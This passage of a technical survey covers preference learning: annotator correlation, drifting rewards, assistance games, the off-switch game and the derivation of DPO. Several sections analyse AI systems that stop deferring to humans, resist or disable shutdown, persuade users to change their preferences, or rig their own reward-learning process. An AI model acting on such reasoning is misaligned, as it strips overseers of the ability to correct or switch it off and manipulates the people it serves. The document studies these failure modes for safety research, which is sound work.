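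Suppose a user prefers detail on both medical and arithmetic questions, with a separate weight for each. If 80% of the labelled prompts are medical, the coverage factor is 1 when the deployed prompts have the same mix. It rises to 1.8 when 80% of the deployed prompts are arithmetic, which weakens the bound as much as discarding two-thirds of the comparisons would.

### Where the proof uses each premise

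Let Vᵢ be the error in label i, meaning the label (1 if the person prefers the first response, 0 otherwise) minus its predicted probability σ(θ* · zᵢ). The proof first shows that the loss function curves upwards at least as steeply as γS. Since θ̂ minimises this loss, it follows that

γ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_S ≤ ‖(1/n) Σ Vᵢzᵢ‖ in the norm given by S⁻¹

The rest of the proof shows that the right-hand side is small.

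| Step | Independent labels | Fixed sampling distribution | Constant and shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss has enough curvature | not used | not used | not used |
| The label errors limit the estimation error | not used | not used | not used |
| Each label error averages zero | not used | not used | used |
| The label errors largely cancel | used | not used | not used |
| A good estimate gives a good policy | not used | used only for the prompts in deployment | used again |

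The first two steps are algebra, and the second still holds if any permitted θ replaces θ*. The third requires a single θ* that gives the right probability for every label. The fourth uses a Bernstein-type inequality to show that n independent errors of bounded size, spread over d directions, have a total of order √(d/n).

A fixed sampling distribution matters least. The bound on θ̂ holds for any questions, whatever their source, as long as they do not depend on the answers. In the last step, ρ only has to describe the prompts the deployed system will receive. If the labelled prompts had a different mix, the theorem still holds with a different coverage factor, provided the learner knows the new mix.

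The proof relies on a constant reward in two ways. It assumes that all the labels reflect one θ*, and that the same θ* still describes the person when the system is in use. The second assumption also requires the reward to be uninfluenced, because the proof uses the same θ* to evaluate every policy, whatever that policy does to the person.

### When labels are correlated

If labels come in groups of m, and two labels in the same group have correlation ρ_c, the variance of their overall average is larger than for independent labels by the design effect:

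design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ_c

With 100 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. Ten thousand labels then carry as much information as about 1,700 independent ones, and the typical error is 2.4 times larger than the usual formula gives. Lee (2026) calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that an evaluator needs about 730 independent judgments to reliably detect that people prefer one model's answers 56% of the time. With this design effect, the evaluator would need about 4,350 judgments.

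A small disagreement among annotators is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. If half the annotators choose the detailed answer 61% of the time and the other half choose it 39% of the time, two labels from the same annotator have that correlation. Since the actual correlation among RLHF annotators is unknown, these calculations show only how much it could matter.

Additional labels from the same annotators help less and less. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of annotators divided by the correlation, which is 2,000 for 100 annotators at a correlation of 0.05. Increasing the number of labels per annotator from 100 to 1,000 raises the effective sample size only from about 1,700 to 1,960. Some real datasets have this many labels per annotator. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) counts 92,900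 training labels from 53 workers in a well-known dataset of summaries, or about 1,750 per worker. At the same correlation, these would be equivalent to about 1,050 independent labels.

The remedy is to recruit more annotators. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) assumes that each label comes from a newly drawn annotator, and on that basis proves that the average of m labels has variance p(1 − p)/m, where p is the share of the population's choices that favour an option. When the same annotators must each give many labels, analysts can at least compute standard errors that account for the grouping of labels by annotator.

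The formula applies directly to an average of answers to one question. For a reward model, the relevant correlation is between the products Vᵢzᵢ, so some shared habits are harmless. An annotator who favours the left-hand response makes correlated errors, but if the layout is random, these errors point in random directions in feature space and cancel. Errors from favouring long responses don't cancel, because they push the same weight in the same direction every time.

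The theory already handles rankings. OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a reward model trained on such comparisons, but with n as the number of rankings, so the 36 comparisons together count as one independent observation.

### When earlier answers determine the next question

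An adaptive learner chooses each comparison based on previous labels, so the fourth step of the proof fails. Suppose a learner repeats a question until the detailed answer wins. If the record contains exactly three questions, the labels must have been loss, loss, win. The list of questions fully determines the labels, so given that list, their errors are not independent.

At the moment the person answers, however, the label is still random with the right probability, so the next Vᵢ averages zero given everything that happened before. The running total of Vᵢzᵢ is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given its history, equals its current value. Martingale versions of the concentration inequalities bound such totals without assuming independence. They typically replace d with something like d × log n, which can make the bound up to three times larger at 10,000 comparisons.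 Zhu and colleagues note that earlier bounds for dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options to compare, have slightly worse logarithmic factors than theirs.

This repair is unnecessary for some adaptive learners. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking next about the pair whose feature difference is least covered by past comparisons. That choice depends on earlier questions but not on earlier answers, so the original bound still applies.

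Martingale bounds let questions depend on earlier answers, but they require each answer's error to average zero given the past. This condition fails when a tired annotator makes errors in runs, or when the assistant's earlier answers have shifted a user's taste. Proofs of regret bounds over repeated rounds of learning rely on the same condition.

### When the reward changes

With a changing reward, the third step fails. Let θᵢ be the person's weights when they gave label i and θ_now their present weights. Measured against θ_now, the error in label i has an average of

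gᵢ = σ(θᵢ · zᵢ) − σ(θ_now · zᵢ)

which is the difference between the probability of that label then and now. The first two steps still hold with θ_now in place of θ*. A short extension of the proof, which is not in the paper, then gives

‖θ̂ − θ_now‖_S ≤ (1/γ) × [C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) + G]

where G is the root-mean-square of the gᵢ. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second does not unless the new labels reflect the present reward more closely than the old ones did. This is why the estimate in the 80-to-20 example stayed 2.0 away from the current preference at any sample size. Ignoring the constant, with 100 features and a typical gap of 5 percentage points, the two terms are equal at 40,000 comparisons. Beyond that, a developer gains more from replacing old labels than from adding similar ones.

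The guarantee weakens gradually as preferences change, so a shift of one or two percentage points makes the bound only slightly worse.

Pessimism does not help with this error. The pessimistic learner considers only weights near θ̂, in a region that shrinks as labels accumulate. If the labels are out of date, the region eventually excludes the person's present weights, and the learner becomes confident in a policy that the person no longer wants. Widening the region by G/γ restores the guarantee but requires a known upper bound on G. Discounting old labels reduces G but also shrinks the effective sample, which is why NS-DPO converges more slowly.

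Differences between raters produce the same kind of term, with i standing for the rater. *PEBS* (2026) handles them with a standard statistical method that averages each rater's own estimate with the overall average. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of that rater's estimate. The result stays close to the rater's own estimate when the rater has given many labels, and close to the overall average otherwise. This method relaxes the assumption that raters share one reward, but it still treats each rater as constant.

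### Repeated judgments about kidney patients

Most preference datasets cannot show whether real labels meet these premises, because they rarely include repeated answers from the same person to the same question. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) deliberately asked people the same questions more than once. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes.

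Each session contained 60 comparisons, and people took part in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled to make the repeats hard to recognise. Of the 1,410 participants, Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

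On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when several features favoured each patient. Keswani and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is more than random noise, since it was related to how difficult the choice was, how many features the person used and how long they deliberated.

The rate of changed answers alone does not contradict a constant reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with a constant reward difference of 2.75 between two options picks the worse one 6% of the time, and a person with a difference of 1.39 does so 20% of the time. The model also predicts more changes on difficult choices, where the difference is small. Evidence against a constant labelling rule has to come from a trend over time.

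Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often the models agreed beyond chance. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

They also split participants by the stability of their answers and of their fitted models. For the 153 people who were unstable in both ways, a Bradley-Terry neural network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 who were stable in both. Noise alone could explain that gap, but it less easily explains why, for the unstable group, the error rate of a network trained on one session rose over later sessions. The rise was statistically significant when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, and narrowly missed significance for the second. Error rates rose less steeply for the other participants.

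This rise could reflect a real change in moral views, or people could have answered more carelessly as the study continued. To help distinguish these explanations, one could check whether a network trained on a late session also predicts that same session badly, because careless answers are hard to predict from any training data.

The stable group's choices are similarly hard to interpret. Its members relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired and took a shortcut, or perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell which happened from choices alone, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

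The study is probably a poor guide to the size of such changes in RLHF, because two weeks is a short time for moral views to change and the participants were laypeople judging invented patients. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for drift in RLHF labels within sessions and over calendar time, after accounting for changes in prompt topics, model versions and labelling instructions.

### A limit that remains when nothing changes

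Even perfectly stable preferences can leave a learner unable to find a good policy. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a labeller who always correctly picks the better of two responses and answers every question the learner asks. They treat a language model as a set of m skills acquired in pretraining, plus a mechanism that decides which skill to apply to each query. The mechanism cannot tell every query apart, so it must treat some different queries the same way.

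For any such model and any training algorithm, some constant utility function provably makes the result worse than the best achievable policy by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This happens because error-free comparisons show which response is better but not by how much.

Suppose an assistant cannot distinguish three equally common kinds of question. Short answers earn 0.1 more reward on two of them, and detailed answers earn 0.9 more on the third. Short answers win two-thirds of the comparisons, but always giving detailed answers produces more total reward. If all three differences were 0.5, the labels would be the same but short answers would be the right choice, so the algorithm cannot determine which case it is in, however much data it has.

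Surprisingly, mistakes by the labeller would help. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, short answers would win about 52% of the comparisons on the first two kinds of question and 29% on the third, so detailed answers would win 55% of all comparisons and the algorithm would choose correctly. The result is therefore compatible with the bound of Zhu and colleagues, whose fourth premise means that the size of each difference can be inferred from the frequency of mistakes.

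Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this premise, because developers normally cannot check how mistakes relate to utility. The exact relationship matters because, if a person instead chooses between responses with probabilities proportional to their utilities, the worst-case loss factor grows at least as fast as m.

They suspect the problem particularly affects reasoning, where habits such as checking one's work help greatly on a few questions and waste a little time on many. In an experiment with 50 questions, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the annotator and choose between two correct answers, one of which included backtracking. It usually preferred the answer without backtracking. People might choose differently, but the result matches the pattern in the example.

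Pairwise comparisons also cannot show how preferences for different responses are correlated, for instance whether people who like one detailed answer tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves this, and proves that choices of the best of three responses can identify these correlations.

Collecting some ratings alongside the comparisons supplies the missing information about how strong preferences are. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor using a number of ratings proportional only to log² m. A rating could simply flag an especially bad response or record how strong a preference is, as long as it tracks the person's actual utility.

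## Assistance games: a hidden reward that never changes

Someone who labels comparisons only judges the comparisons they are given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which the person also has a reason to volunteer information. Researchers now usually call such games assistance games. The "robot" in these games can be any system that acts for a person, including a chat assistant.

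### The robot's belief about θ

The game starts with one random draw of the initial state and the reward parameter θ. Both players know the distribution these are drawn from, but only the human sees θ. In each round, both players observe the state, choose actions and receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The state then changes according to a transition rule, while θ stays the same for the whole game.

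The best pair of policies is hard to compute because only the human knows θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator who sees everything except θ. Each round, the coordinator picks the robot's action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human then takes the action the rule assigns to the true θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP with a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. The full state is the pair (s, θ), and only θ is hidden. To play optimally, the robot needs only the current state s and its current belief, the probability it assigns to each θ.

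Each human action updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

belief in θ after the action ∝ belief in θ before × P(action | state, θ)

If the hidden quantity could change, the robot would need a second step to carry its belief forward to the next round:

belief in θ′ next round = Σ P(θ′ | θ) × belief in θ after the action

where the sum runs over all values of θ. In an assistance game, P(θ′ | θ) is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 otherwise, so the second step changes nothing. This is where the constant reward enters the mathematics. An action from the first round remains as good a clue to the present θ as it ever was. The reduction to a POMDP would still work if θ drifted by a known rule, because θ is already part of the state, but the robot would then need the second step.

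The reduced problem is still large. With five human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator can choose among 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) rules for the human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor without losing optimality. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales assistance games to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values of θ, but each game still begins by sampling θ from a fixed distribution.

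### Why the human teaches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02 in total. The robot would infer that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one item of each kind, the two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

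A robot that ignores this motive learns less. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers robots that interpret people's actions as if the people were working alone. Suppose one goal has one best action and a second goal has two, including that one. If the robot starts with equal belief in both goals and sees the human take the shared action, its belief in the first goal rises to at most two-thirds, however reliably the human chooses.

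The human has reason to teach, and the robot has reason to ask questions, only if θ stays the same until the robot uses what it has learned. If θ were redrawn at random after the human's turn, the robot would make 50 of each whatever it had seen, and the human would have no reason to give up even 0.02 of reward to teach it.

### The off-switch game

The best-known application is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot considers an action that is worth U to the human, but it does not know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's incentive to wait is

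Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U proceed.

Suppose an assistant is about to send an email for its user. The email is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The user knows which it is but sometimes presses the wrong button.

| Chance that the email is bad | User's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
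| 30% | 0% | 4 | 7 |
| 30% | 10% | 4 | 6 |
| 30% | 40% | 4 | 3 |
| 5% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 |

In this example, as long as the email is more likely good than bad, the assistant should wait exactly when the user's error rate is below the chance that the email is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. For a human who makes mistakes and a robot with a normally distributed belief, they derive

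Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human's decision responds more strongly to U.

In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the available evidence, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

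The game lasts one round, so θ only has to stay the same between the human's decision and its result. The assumption that θ is constant matters more over repeated rounds. Suppose the user has a 2% error rate and approves the first email. The chance that this kind of email is bad falls from 30% to 0.9%, below the user's error rate, so an assistant that considers one round at a time will send the next such email without asking.

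### Objections that apply even if θ is constant

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this loss of deference into a general objection that a robot may do even better by learning its target from people and then no longer deferring to them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's answer to computer scientist Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related problem, which is that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game, and a robot with other sources might disable the switch, study those sources and then decide.

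One answer is that a robot with a correct model should stop deferring at this point. In the email example, the robot makes fewer mistakes than the user. This answer fails if the model is wrong, which is when people most need an off switch.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With probability 10%, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. These losses average 2.5 per game, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average.

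Adding a shutdown command does not help if the faulty robot decides whether to obey. If programmers make the robot obey automatically, the human can earn 0.9 on average, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. Under an earlier proposal, the robot would check whether its model predicts the human's early choices, and defer permanently if it does not. Carey replies that a robot that confuses two actions could pass this check and still keep taking the wrong one.

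Deference can also fail without a programming error. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a robot might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if the robot has private information, the best policy sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the human and robot exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less.

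On the other side, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that human interference is a credible signal of what people want, so an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to it. The paper accepts that this argument does not cover agents that care little about those preferences. Carey's faulty robot is a harder case because it is built to serve the human but has the wrong formula for doing so.

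### If θ drifts on its own

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot defers to an imperfectly rational human only if the robot is uncertain. Drift keeps the robot uncertain. Suppose the user's opinion of such emails has a 5% chance of reversing before each round. After the first approval, the second step of the belief update raises the chance that the next email is bad from 0.9% to 5.8%. This chance never starts a round below 5%, however many emails the user approves. The user's error rate is only 2%, so the assistant keeps asking.

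The benefit disappears if the assistant wrongly assumes that θ is constant. It then stops asking after the first approval, and if the switch is its only source of information, it never notices a reversal. After ten rounds, the user's opinion has a 33% chance of differing from the original. Lasting deference also requires the user to know about the change. Someone who approves emails out of habit makes mistakes more often after a reversal.

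The robot may not need a model of how θ changes. Krishnamurthy analyses a constant-step algorithm that gradually discards old evidence and can follow a reward as it jumps between values, without using the probabilities of the jumps.

Some guarantees hold even if θ changes every round. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human who sees the current θ each round and an assistant who sees only the human's action and the resulting reward. Both players learn as they go. Their total reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

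The theorem allows the reward to change, but the sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins, so that play cannot influence it. Suppose instead that an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. There are five possible preferences, the human has four signals, and the assistant earns 1 by naming the current preference. The best fixed pair of policies succeeds at least 80% of the time, but the adversary can hold the learners to 50%. This is less than even 63% of the benchmark, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. A real person's preferences would probably respond to an assistant in less hostile ways, which might allow better results.

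### If the human is still learning θ

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) keeps θ constant but does not assume that the human knows it. Each round, the human requests an option, the robot delivers it or another one, and the human experiences the reward. The robot sees only the requests.

If the human already knows the best option and makes only random slips, the robot can deliver whichever option the human has requested most often, and its total regret stays bounded. The same strategy can fail for a human who is still learning. Suppose short answers are better on average, but the first one happens to disappoint. The user starts requesting detailed answers, the assistant delivers them, and neither tries a short answer again. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of trap can keep the regret per round above zero. The robot can escape it by occasionally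 delivering each option, less and less often over time, provided the human requests the option with the best record so far more often than any other.

A worse learner can be easier to help. Someone who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure never settles on the best option, but the robot can tell from each request whether the previous option succeeded. If success and failure are the only possible rewards, the robot can therefore do as well as if it saw every reward itself.

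In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a robot with the correct model of these switchers raised their total reward by 3.75, while a robot that assumed they already knew their preferences lowered it by 1.97. The same mistaken assumption left four of the five simulated kinds of learner worse off than without help, though real people may learn differently from any of the five.

For the off-switch game, this suggests that a robot should give a person's decisions more weight as the person gains experience, even though θ never changes.

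### If the robot can change θ

The POMDP could also let the robot's actions influence θ, by replacing P(θ′ | θ) with P(θ′ | θ, a_R). Carroll and colleagues study this influence in dynamic-reward MDPs (DR-MDPs), though they assume the person's reward functions are known. If θ can change, the designer has to decide which value of θ the robot's objective uses.

In the email example, asking is worth 7 if there is a 30% chance that the email is bad and the user makes no errors. If the assistant can first persuade the user to value the email at +10 in every case, and the objective uses the changed θ, persuading and then asking is worth 10. The assistant does not interfere with the off switch, and after being persuaded, the user never wants to press it. The theorem about deference still holds, but it no longer protects the user's original preference.

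If the objective uses the original θ, persuasion is worth only 4, because the persuaded user also approves the bad emails, so the assistant does better by asking honestly. But if there is a 40% chance that the user's opinion has since reversed for unrelated reasons, the user has a 40% error rate as judged by the original θ. The assistant then does better by sending the email without asking, which overrides a user who is right about what they want now. These are two of several possible objectives.

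Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, lists the "plasticity of human preferences" among the open problems for assistance games. He distinguishes two questions. The philosophical question is how to decide for someone whose preferences change, and the practical one is how to avoid giving AI systems an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. He argues that social media algorithms that select content already learn to make people's clicks more predictable.

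*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) states when such an incentive can arise. It calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the process only discovers facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change. A standard assistance game qualifies, because θ is drawn before the robot's first action. The paper also defines a weaker condition, unriggable, which holds if the reward function the agent ends up with is the same on average under every policy.

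Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. In a small grid, reaching the money is worth 10 to a future banker, reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a future doctor, and each step costs 0.1. They treat the mother's answer as the correct one.

| What the parents would answer | What the learning agent does | Its true reward | Reward of an agent that uses the mother's answer |
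|---|---|---|---|
| Mother: banker. Father: doctor. | Asks the mother, though it already knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both: doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, and each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The process is riggable in the first two cases. In the first, the detour to the mother lowers the reward by 0.4 whichever career is right, yet the agent takes it so that the process will settle on the easier reward function. In the second, the agent avoids a question because it knows the answer would give it a harder goal. The third process is unriggable, since each career is equally likely whichever parent the agent asks, but the agent still picks the more convenient source.

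Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward function that the agent would have learned under some fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise whatever someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that doesn't change what the envelope would have contained.

For an assistance game, the corresponding target is the θ that the person would have had without the robot. This removes the incentive to persuade, but the robot has to estimate preferences that the person may no longer have. An assistant that got its user interested in chess would keep treating chess as worthless to them. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle much of it in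 advance.

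## The KL-regularized objective and the derivation of DPO

In an assistance game, the robot stays uncertain about the person's reward while it acts. RLHF instead estimates the reward first and then optimizes a policy as if the estimate were correct. For a prompt x, the optimization stage maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, and π_ref is the reference policy. This problem has an exact solution, from which DPO follows in a few steps.

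### The best policy under a KL penalty

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution by reweighting the reference policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalizer Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for the reward and substituting the result into J gives

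J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, and the objective is lower by β × KL(π, π*) for any other policy π.

Suppose a user's rewards are 0.9 for a detailed answer and 0.1 for a short one, and the reference policy gives each half the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the detailed answer 69% of the time and scores 0.578 on the KL-regularized objective, compared with 0.569 for a policy that gives it 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the detailed answer 99.97% of the time.

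With two options, the formula adds the reward difference divided by β to the reference policy's log-odds. If β is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, the best policy picks the detailed answer as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts the user would. With a smaller β, the policy picks the user's preferred answer more often than that.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the same result with Lagrange multipliers and points out that a response the reference policy never gives also has probability zero under π*, however high its reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a particular long response can be so small that π* hardly ever produces it.

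The solution holds for any function r, including one that describes nobody's preferences. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states the remaining requirement, that the reward and the reference model are "assumed to be fixed" for a given prompt and response. They only have to stay fixed while the policy varies. If changing π also changed r, Z(x) would change too, and the first term of J would no longer be the same for every policy. This step therefore requires that the policy not influence the reward, but the reward can still differ between people or change over time for other reasons.

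### From the best policy to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Standard RLHF avoids it by searching for the best policy with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by using the formula in reverse:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Any policy that gives every response a nonzero probability is the best policy for some reward, and this formula recovers that reward up to a constant for each prompt. In the example with β = 1, the logarithms of 0.69/0.5 and 0.31/0.5 are 0.32 and −0.48. They differ by 0.8, as the two rewards do, and adding log Z(x) = 0.58 to each gives the original rewards, 0.9 and 0.1.

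The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Substituting the formula for both rewards therefore cancels β log Z(x). The probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l becomes σ(β × m), where

m = log [π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x)] − log [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

DPO replaces the unknown π* in this expression with the policy π being trained, and fits π by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(β × m) over the comparisons, with y_w as the preferred response. Zhao describes m as the policy's log-odds corrected for the reference policy's log-odds.

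Rafailov and colleagues prove that this change of variables can represent every reward function, up to an additive constant for each prompt. DPO is therefore a Bradley-Terry fit in which the policy represents the reward. The gradient from each comparison pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, in proportion to σ(−β × m), so comparisons that the current policy ranks wrongly count for more.

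In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to write positive continuations of film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this stage, at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. The same classifier labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so by design the labels reflected the reward to be maximised.

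A second experiment used human comparisons of forum-post summaries, and GPT-4 judged the results. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. The preferences stayed the same when the prompts changed to news articles, because GPT-4 judged both kinds of summary by similar instructions.

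### One reward in two roles

The derivation uses the reward r both as the rule that produced the labels, in the Bradley-Terry model, and as the quantity to maximise, in the KL-regularized objective. Substituting one formula into the other is valid only if both rewards are the same function, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues ensure this by assuming a "static dataset" of labels generated by a single latent reward. Standard RLHF makes the same assumption when a developer passes the reward model to the optimizer, but the developer can inspect or correct that model first, whereas DPO builds the assumption into the loss.

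If the two rewards differ, DPO finds the best policy for the reward that best fits the labels. In the 80-to-20 example, with three old labels for every new one, suppose the reference policy chooses A and B equally often.

| Policy | Chance of A at β = 1 | Chance of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all the labels | 65% | 99.8% |
| Best policy for the current reward | 20% | about one in a million |

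At β = 1, DPO stops at 65% because the gradients from the two sets of labels then cancel. There are 65 labels for A to every 35 for B, but each label for A has a gradient weight of 0.35 and each label for B has a weight of 0.65. The higher weight on wrongly ranked comparisons does not specifically favor new labels, since the loss is the same for a new label as for an old one that went against the majority.

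A policy π falls short of the best policy π* by β × KL(π, π*). Under the current reward, with β = 1, DPO's policy falls short by 0.48 and the untrained reference policy by only 0.22, so the person would have been better off if the developer had not trained on these labels.

When annotators disagree, a similar mismatch skews DPO towards the majority. Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO describes two fixes. EM-DPO estimates several types of preference and a policy for each, and MinMax-DPO then chooses a policy that minimizes the largest regret of any group. Both methods drop the assumption that all annotators share one reward, but they still assume that each type's reward is constant.

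### When the reference policy moves

Developers often repeat preference training in rounds, with new comparisons each time, and use the policy from one round as the reference policy for the next. If round k has reward r_k and reaches its exact optimum, then

π_k ∝ π_(k−1) × exp(r_k/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Applying this K times from a first reference policy π_0 gives

π_K ∝ π_0 × exp((r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K)/β)

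The final policy is optimal for the sum of all past rewards, which may differ greatly from the latest reward. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) shows the same identity in reinforcement learning, where penalising departures from the previous policy is equivalent to maximising the sum of all past value estimates plus an entropy term. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) identifies the update as mirror descent, a standard optimization method.

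The numbers in this example are made up. A policy starts by choosing A and B equally often, and β = 1. The person prefers A by a reward difference of 1.39 for three rounds, then prefers B by the same amount. In each round, the reward is estimated perfectly from that round's labels alone.

| Round | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of A, reference reset every round | Chance of A, reference fixed at the start |
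|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.39 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | +1.39 | 16/17 | 4/5 |
| 3 | +1.39 | 64/65 | 4/5 |
| 4 | −1.39 | 16/17 | 1/5 |
| 5 | −1.39 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | −1.39 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 7 | −1.39 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

In round 4, the policy with a moving reference chooses A 94% of the time, although the reward estimate is correct and uses no old labels, because the reference policy retains the old preference. Undoing that preference takes as many rounds as building it up did, and reaching the policy that a fixed reference gives immediately takes one more round.

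Resetting the reference is popular because it helps when the goal stays the same. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared the two choices when training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. Resetting the reference raised the model's scores on two sets of problems from 79.9 to 83.9 and from 48.0 to 51.2. The correct answer to a math problem does not change between rounds, so the rewards from past rounds all still push the model toward it.

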